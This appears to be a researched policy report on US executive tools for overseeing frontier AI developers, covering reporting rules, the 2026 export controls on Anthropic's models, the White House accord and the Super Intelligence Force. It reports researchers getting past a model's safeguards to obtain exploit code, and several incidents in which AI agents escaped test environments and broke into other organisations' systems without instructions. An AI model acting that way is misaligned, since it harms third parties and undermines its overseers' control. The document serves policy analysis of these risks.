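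White House lawyers who want to bind AI developers therefore have to find a statute, usually one that Congress wrote for another purpose, and show that it covers what they want to require. OSTP can draft an order directing a department to use a statutory power, but it can't create one. In both of the main AI cases, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled the work. BIS runs export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military.

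### Biden's reporting requirement

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies had to report:

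- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The government was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A company that reported an alarming test result could still release its model, because the section only required companies to report information.

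The order let Commerce decide which models were large enough to report. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The duty also covered a computing cluster if its machines were in one data centre with fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the 10^26 threshold. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, and at 40% the same run would take about 29 days.

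Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly a fifth of the threshold. It estimates roughly 4 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3, about four times the threshold. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, a month after Trump repealed the order, but the duty also covered companies that were only planning such a model, so the government could have learned of a large training run well before the release.

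A computing threshold is easy to apply because a company knows before training starts roughly how much computing it will use. But it measures danger only indirectly. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. As training methods improve, a model below a fixed threshold can do what once took a much larger one. The order required Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, but the updates would have helped only if they kept pace with these improvements.

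### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the law, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents had delegated this power to Commerce, which had delegated it to BIS.

BIS sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. They would also have to answer follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A company that no longer met the criteria would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with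 nothing new in them. BIS would keep the information confidential.

In the proposal, BIS tied each kind of information to military supply. Defence contractors were already putting AI into aircraft, signals equipment and cyber defence tools. BIS argued that the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build the largest models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS also wanted the results of tests for dangerous abilities, because hostile states or terrorists might use the models and the defence industry might have to respond.

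The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that important sections of the order went beyond the act. It read the statute's definition of "national defense" as limited, and said earlier presidents had used the act to address physical shortages and production crises, whereas Biden was using it to regulate a technology.

This objection is stronger against some parts of the reporting duty than others. The act's wording on information is broad, and a survey of who can build large models resembles an ordinary industry study. A permanent requirement to report whether a model can copy itself looks much more like safety regulation. BIS had an argument for that requirement, but a judge could reasonably have asked why Congress would put AI safety oversight in a law about military supply.

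The repeal of Executive Order 14110 left open whether the White House can bind AI developers without a new law. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through another titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He needed no vote or new rulemaking to withdraw the instruction to collect reports. The Defense Production Act didn't change, so a later president could order similar reports if the act is still in force. Congress has to renew most of it periodically.

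Biden's order also relied on a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is the main law behind American sanctions. The order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyber attacks. These rules would have covered foreign developers who rented American computers, whom the duty on American companies might miss.

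### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the June order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known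 American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Officials had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later claimed that the controls came two hours after such a refusal. *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (Infobae, 2026) notes that the outlet relaying his account hadn't independently confirmed it.

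Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, favours the company's account.

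### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public proposal or comment period. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both legal provisions the letter cited. One deals with military intelligence uses in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries and didn't identify any such use. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits the subject better but doesn't establish that letting someone use a model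 is an export.

Applying export rules to people who only use a model is the harder legal problem. The rules cover technology that leaves the country and technology that someone "releases" to a foreign national inside the United States. A laboratory that gave a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably be releasing technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or the source code. BIS has said in the past that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

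One of the government's two possible replies was that access makes distillation possible, and so may eventually give away part of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the program with a foreigner in the United States as a release.

Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, a hacking tool. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute. He still considers the legal basis plausible. But he points out that in January 2026 the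 House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill would hardly have seemed necessary if existing law clearly covered such use.

The controls ended before any court ruled on them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It claimed that the directive exceeded the export control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and reportedly planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger usually has to argue that Commerce went beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. When the controls ended a week after the company sued, it had much less left to ask for.

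### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

By then the company had trained a new filter that, by its own measure, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint work, and report serious bypasses quickly. The German broadcaster DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to Anthropic's security commitments.

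Some of this collaboration was already under way, as Anthropic had worked for ten weeks with OSTP, ONCD, the Treasury and Commerce on the approach behind the June order, but the controls probably sped it up. They also led to firm commitments on early access, which the June order had left voluntary. Horizon points out that neither that order nor NSPM-11 mentions export controls.

The controls caused considerable disruption. Customers and American security teams using Mythos 5 for defence lost access without warning. Barring foreign employees could have removed researchers needed to fix the problem. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the decision as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. A process with published criteria would have made it easier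 to dispel the suspicion that officials acted out of hostility, though neither fact shows that they did.

Critics objected to the method more than to the idea of intervening. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued that the country has no trusted process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedies, so officials resort to emergency controls and private pressure. The government's best answer is that a real cyber threat may require action before a hearing can be held. That argument supports a power to act quickly for a few days more than a secret letter with no end date.

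### Conditions on federal purchases

The government can set terms for what it buys, but a developer can decline the contract. Congress's procurement laws limit how officials write contracts and exclude suppliers. The administration has used contract terms to demand models free of ideological bias, but the AI Action Plan left out the weapons safeguards that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed as a contract condition.

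The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance shows that a buyer can also use this power to loosen a developer's safety limits. The "supply chain risk" label that followed did more than end a contract. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* describes it as a blacklisting that was to take effect later in 2026. Anthropic sued and by November had asked the full appeals court to review the case. Michael expected the government to win. Rozenshtein, writing in June, called the label "legally dubious".

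The military's growing use of AI makes its contracts more valuable. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) quotes Michael in June putting the number of monthly users at 1.5 million, up from about 80,000 six months earlier. By November he put it at about 1.7 million of the department's 3.5 million employees. But growing use also makes the department harder to satisfy with a weaker product, and an agency that needs the best models can't easily walk away from the few companies that make them. Michael said he prefers American open-source models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but acknowledged that none is at the frontier yet.

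Purchasing conditions could still improve safety. Before buying a model, an agency could require the developer to share its test results or let outside experts inspect its security. Since developers usually sell similar models to everyone, a condition that changed how a company trained or secured its model could protect other customers too. But a developer that didn't want federal business could ignore these conditions.

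### Can existing laws do the job?

On 4 November 2026 Michael, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Task Force, told a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, that "in the next week or two" the government would publish the laws and regulations that already apply to American AI laboratories. Trump had announced the task force in October as the Super Intelligence Force. *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Michael's fear of "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry". He wanted to reassure the public that companies would do the right thing, so he presented the list as an alternative to a new act of Congress.

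Michael had already told The Information that existing laws were more than enough. According to Infobae, he based this on his own reading and on what Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had told him. He also said the government could use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate, and that the Justice Department could enforce the rules.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The agency can demand documents and take companies to court, and its settlements often bind a company for 20 years. If a developer advertised safeguards it didn't have, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case.

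This power is less useful against frontier risks before anyone has been harmed or misled. The general ban doesn't require a developer to test a model or report a dangerous result, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of it. A deception case also depends on what the company promised, so the FTC has less basis for one against a developer that says little about safety than against one that publishes detailed commitments. Relying on this law alone could therefore discourage companies from making such commitments.

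Criminal law has a similar gap. The June order tells the Justice Department to prioritize AI-assisted crimes under existing statutes, and the Congressional Research Service lists statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. These laws work against a person who uses a model to rob a bank, but they are harder to apply when OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face without instructions, because the computer intrusion law generally requires that someone intended to gain access.

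A list of existing laws would not add any duties, but it could help a small developer that can't afford a large legal team, and it would show Congress which risks no law covers. If the list contained no law requiring tests before release, it would support the case for the legislation that Michael hoped to avoid.

### How the powers compare

| Power | Speed | Reach | Risk in court | How a later president could reverse it |
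|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act reports | About three months from the order to the first survey | Every American developer or cluster above a threshold, but only for information | Moderate; weaker for safety tests than for industry surveys | Revoke the order in a day |
| Export control letter | Hours | One company and its foreign users; in practice it can take a model offline | High when it covers ordinary use of a model | Withdraw the letter |
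| Purchasing conditions | Usually months, as contracts come up | Only companies that want federal business | Low for ordinary terms, higher for a blacklisting | Change the terms of new contracts |
| FTC enforcement | Months or years | Companies whose claims or practices break the law | Low for clear deception, higher for new theories | Change the agency's priorities; settlements can outlast a president |

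The export control letter was the only one of these tools that stopped a release, though it has one of the weakest legal foundations. That weakness did little to restrain the government in June, because a lawsuit could have taken months and Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of users waiting, had strong reason to negotiate. An administration that keeps such controls brief may rarely have to defend them in court.

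The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act treated developers much more evenly, because every company above the threshold had to answer the same questions. It would have given officials an early view of new models, including unreleased ones, but by itself it gave them no way to act on what they learned. A president could use the reports to find a dangerous model and an export control letter to restrict it, but both powers would still depend on contested readings of statutes that Congress didn't write for frontier AI.

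Anthropic and OpenAI both disliked case-by-case decisions about access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that they were pressing the administration to turn the review process in the June order into settled rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had gone further days before the Commerce letter arrived, arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should step in if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off. Congress could decide what evidence justifies a restriction, how long it may last before a judge reviews it, and whether it must apply to rival models with the same abilities. A later president would then have to persuade Congress to change those rules.

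## What do the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force change?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to control and audit frontier models. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. These steps changed what the largest companies have promised and which officials they deal with, but gave the government no new legal power over AI developers.

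### The incidents behind the accord

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, other laboratories disclosed their own incidents. Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also reported that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

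These incidents raised a problem that the June order's test of hacking skill hadn't addressed, since the agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. In the accord, the companies promise controls to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Neither the AI Action Plan nor the June order contains a similar provision for developers, so this clause is the best evidence that the summer's incidents influenced policy.

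Company leaders also wanted a slower pace. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for one in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump largely dismissed the warnings, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton told CNBC that month that a pause wasn't a good strategy because other countries would keep developing the technology. David Sacks supported slowing down but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The accord is close to Sacks's position because it leaves the companies to police themselves.

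The midterm elections were five weeks away, and AI was unpopular. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. The administration therefore had a political reason to announce something on safety, and the incidents help explain what it chose.

### What the six companies promised

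Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The text fills a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of it. Each company is to have four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
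- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a model in training escapes its test environment and starts probing a hospital's website. The controls should detect this and cut the connection. If they don't, the internal team should find out why and have the gap closed. The auditor should check that the repair works, perhaps by staging a similar escape. If managers delay the repair to keep a launch on schedule, the board committee should overrule them.

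The accord covers more than the June order does. It includes biological and chemical risks, and it applies during training, so it could cover models that a company never releases. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no certification process. The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test or who the auditors will be. Its four layers don't require companies to publish an audit, tell the government about a bad one or delay a release because of it.

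Trump called the accord "morally binding", and some of his officials think it has legal weight too. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Scott Kupor, a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, and others believe outside audits and direct reports to the board carry consequences under securities law that rival ordinary government oversight.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) gives this view some support. If a listed company departs from a public commitment in a way that seriously misleads investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission could bring a case. Regulators and private parties could also sue over unfair or deceptive practices. The promises might also affect companies that didn't sign, because customers could write the four layers into contracts, and insurers or courts could come to treat them as reasonable care.

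As in an FTC deception case, much depends on how specific the promise was. The accord uses the word "robust", and it would be hard to prove that a company's controls weren't robust. Investors also can't compare a company's claims with an audit they never see. The reports to the board could still matter after an accident, since directors who had received a written warning would struggle to deny knowing about the danger.

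### How the accord compares with the promises of 2023

The Biden White House published voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the first group of companies to join, and 16 had joined by late 2024. Of the accord's six signatories, only xAI is not among those 16. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple made the earlier commitments but didn't sign the accord.

The table compares the accord with the 2023 commitments that FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes.

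| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external security testing | Monitoring of capabilities and behaviour during training and use |
| Models that hack without instructions | Nothing specific | Controls to prevent it |
| Checks on the company's own controls | Nothing specific | An internal team and an outside auditor |
| Board oversight | None | An independent committee |
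| Sharing information | Progress towards sharing it | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Protection against intruders and disloyal staff | Work on cybersecurity and insider threats | Not in the four layers |
| Ways for outsiders to report problems | Promised | Not in the four layers |
| Public reports on what systems can do | Promised | Not in the four layers |
| AI-generated content | Technology to detect it | Not in the four layers |
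| Research on risks to society | Promised | Not in the four layers |

The accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments but more specific about who inside a company is responsible. A company could meet their promise of external testing by inviting testers to look at one model. Under the accord, an outsider must judge whether the company's whole system of controls works, and the findings go to directors who can overrule the managers.

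MIT Technology Review assessed how well companies had kept their 2023 promises after a year. According to FedScoop, it found some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, insider threats, research on societal risks and watermarking, which puts a hidden mark in AI-generated content. It found that companies had more work to do on public reports about their systems' capabilities and on ways for third parties to report problems. Those two measures would have helped outsiders check the other promises, and the accord omits both.

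This evidence doesn't show that the 2023 promises caused the progress. Companies have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, and FedScoop notes that they may have done the work anyway. The promises did prompt some disclosure. Google published progress updates in 2023, and Salesforce reported in 2024 that it had improved its red-teaming and reduced toxic output in one feature.

After Trump's election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only some, including Inflection AI, explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Support for the accord could also become less certain under the next president, although a company that has already appointed an auditor and a board committee would have to take a visible step to remove them.

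### The meeting of 3 December

The accord set no deadlines, but two months later officials and companies added some. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. CNA and The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* carry the same short Reuters report, based entirely on a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to | What an outsider could check |
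|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | The auditor's name, if the company discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance | Usually nothing, unless the company reports the meeting |

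The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. They are less useful for judging quality, since a company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and delay the first audit for months. The wording on the board committees is also weaker than the rest, because the companies "will aim" to hold those meetings.

Companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly will have no agreed standard to judge the controls against. Mondaq compares the arrangement with the independent testing that companies routinely use in finance and manufacturing. But a financial auditor works to published accounting standards and answers to a regulator. The accord provides for neither, and the companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors.

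By early December outsiders could verify who had signed the accord, what it contained and which dates the White House had announced, but not whether any company's controls worked. The government wasn't necessarily much better able to check. An India Narrative report relayed by IANS argued that Washington would depend on the companies' assurances until it could assess advanced systems itself. The renamed testing centre, CAISSI, has agreements with all six signatories except Meta and Nvidia. It could compare an auditor's findings with its own tests, but none of the four layers assigns it that task.

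At the meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The Reuters report doesn't include the evidence behind that assessment.

### A new name and perhaps a new definition

The White House's order on terminology, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law allows. They don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week before the order that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and Kratsios used the new term at the UN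 Security Council the next day.

Arnold & Porter advises companies that the order changes very little for now. It amends no statute, places no duties on private parties and has no penalties. Section 3 could matter later. It gives Kratsios, as science adviser, 60 days to send the president draft legislative language for a federal definition of "super intelligence". He must also assess whether that definition should replace the existing legal definition of AI, list the statutes that would need amendment, and recommend any further executive action.

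The 60 days ended on 28 November. By early December, there seems to have been no public report that Kratsios had delivered the proposal. He may still have met the deadline, since the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, as Arnold & Porter point out.

Until the president or Congress changes it, "super intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section defines this as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The definition covers a frontier model, but also a simple program that recommends which loans a bank should approve. Researchers normally mean something very different. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the usual meaning of superintelligence as a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human intellect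 in every domain.

The order points Kratsios towards a third meaning, because his definition must reflect the capabilities described in the order's first section. There, Trump claims that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

If Congress required every developer of "super intelligence" to report safety incidents to the government, the definition of that term would determine which developers had to report.

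| System | Existing legal definition of AI | Definition based on the order's first section | Researchers' usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's loan program | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| A frontier model of 2026 | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A future system that outperforms people at every mental task | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The same provision could therefore apply to thousands of companies, a handful or none. The scope of older laws could change too. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with a narrow definition of "super intelligence" throughout the federal code, the loan program might fall outside rules that now cover it.

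In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence and banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The administration's use of the same word already complicates debate over the ban. Under its interim definition, a ban on "super intelligence" would sound like a ban on all AI, though the bill's own terms would decide what it covered.

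According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the same bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, and violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. A compute threshold avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence, but GPT-4 had probably passed this one by 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced it.

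Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Kratsios's proposal may have more effect through executive action. In late November, Trump discussed the term "super intelligence" and claimed that SEC chairman Paul Atkins would "soon be making that term mandatory". According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and could be challenged under the First Amendment as compelled speech. Such a rule would change how companies describe their products but not how they test them.

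### What the Super Intelligence Force does

Trump announced the Force in a social media post that ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces in full. He had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, a military branch that Congress created, but the new Force is a temporary group of officials who already have other jobs.

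Trump named four leaders for the Force. Clayton heads it, and the other three are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, and Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

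The Wall Street Journal's report on the Force's charter gives the most specific account of its work. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relays that report, the Force will review AI risks and the government's existing ways of collecting reports on hacks, breaches and other incidents. It will also recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. If that period runs from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027.

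The review of incident reporting is the part most relevant to frontier safety. Much of what the public knows about this summer's incidents came from the companies, and a firm that stayed silent might have avoided scrutiny. The Force could recommend that one federal office receive incident reports on a standard form. But if it stays within existing authorities, it may have trouble finding one that can require every developer to use the form.

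The charter also limits how far the Force is likely to go. Officials told the Journal that it would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Michael has argued that existing laws are enough. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences, but he also suggested the group might divide AI regulation among several federal agencies.

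The Force will find it hard to judge the accord because its report is due the day after the companies' January deadline, when some auditors will have been at work for only a month. A later review is possible, since the administration can extend the Force's term or transfer its functions to a government agency. In the meantime, the Force is the closest thing the accord has to a supervisor, because its members agreed on the milestones with the companies.

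Ferguson, a member of the Force, heads an agency that is investigating several of the companies the Force is supposed to engage with. His knowledge of their conduct could make the Force's report better informed, but companies may be less open with the Force because his agency could take them to court.

### What is left for OSTP?

Kratsios isn't one of the four leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to the group. The Journal's longer list of members also includes Wiles, her deputy Richard Walters and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are to take part from outside government. Kratsios isn't among the names Hindustan Times relays from the Journal, but that list is incomplete, so he may still be a member.

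His only known task in the September measures is the definition. OSTP also has to pay for publishing the terminology order. Both tasks concern what the government calls AI more than how it manages the risks.

OSTP may have more influence through the testing centre. The Force will need test results to assess AI's risks, and if the reports about CAISSI are right, some of its senior officials answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. But Clayton could get much of the evidence on cyber risk without asking OSTP, because the NSA belongs to the intelligence community he oversees and its director already decides which models count as covered frontier models.

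### Is this a turn towards the security agencies?

One interpretation is that the White House now treats AI mainly as a security matter. Clayton has called AI a "national security issue", and according to Eastern Eye, his appointment gives the policy a strong security dimension. The appointment also extends the intelligence chief's role well beyond his usual work. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes him as taking charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy.

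Supporters of the choice can argue that an intelligence director hears early about foreign AI programmes and can discuss classified test results. Critics can answer that intelligence agencies publish little, and that many questions about AI, such as what a company owes its customers, have nothing to do with foreign threats. ETV Bharat also notes that Clayton has no background in the technology industry.

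Clayton's career suggests another reading, in which Trump chose people who know how to supervise companies through disclosure and internal controls. Clayton was a Wall Street lawyer, then chairman of the SEC and later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He became intelligence director only this summer. Of the other leaders, only Michael holds a security post. Ferguson runs a consumer protection and competition agency, and Kupor comes from Silicon Valley. The accord also relies on methods from corporate law, such as auditors and board committees.

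Curi emphasises the politics inside the administration. Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary review of new models. Her sources said the government had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google this way. Sacks and Michael worried that slower development or new rules would reduce competition. Colleagues expected Clayton to bring the two camps together, much as he coordinates the intelligence agencies. That would explain why Trump wanted a coordinator without a long record in AI policy, and perhaps why Kratsios, who has one, didn't get the job.

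The evidence so far fits the second and third readings better than the first. Security officials have gained influence since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but the Force's first known agreement with the companies dealt with auditors and board meetings, not secret tests or surveillance. Its February recommendations could change this assessment, especially if the Force proposes moving its work to an intelligence agency.

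Congress may act first. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a roadmap that calls for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Lau and colleagues list it among the proposals put to the incoming Democratic majority. The accord's signatories have already accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so they would find it awkward to oppose a bill that only codified those steps. They could still object to the power to halt deployment, which they never promised to accept.
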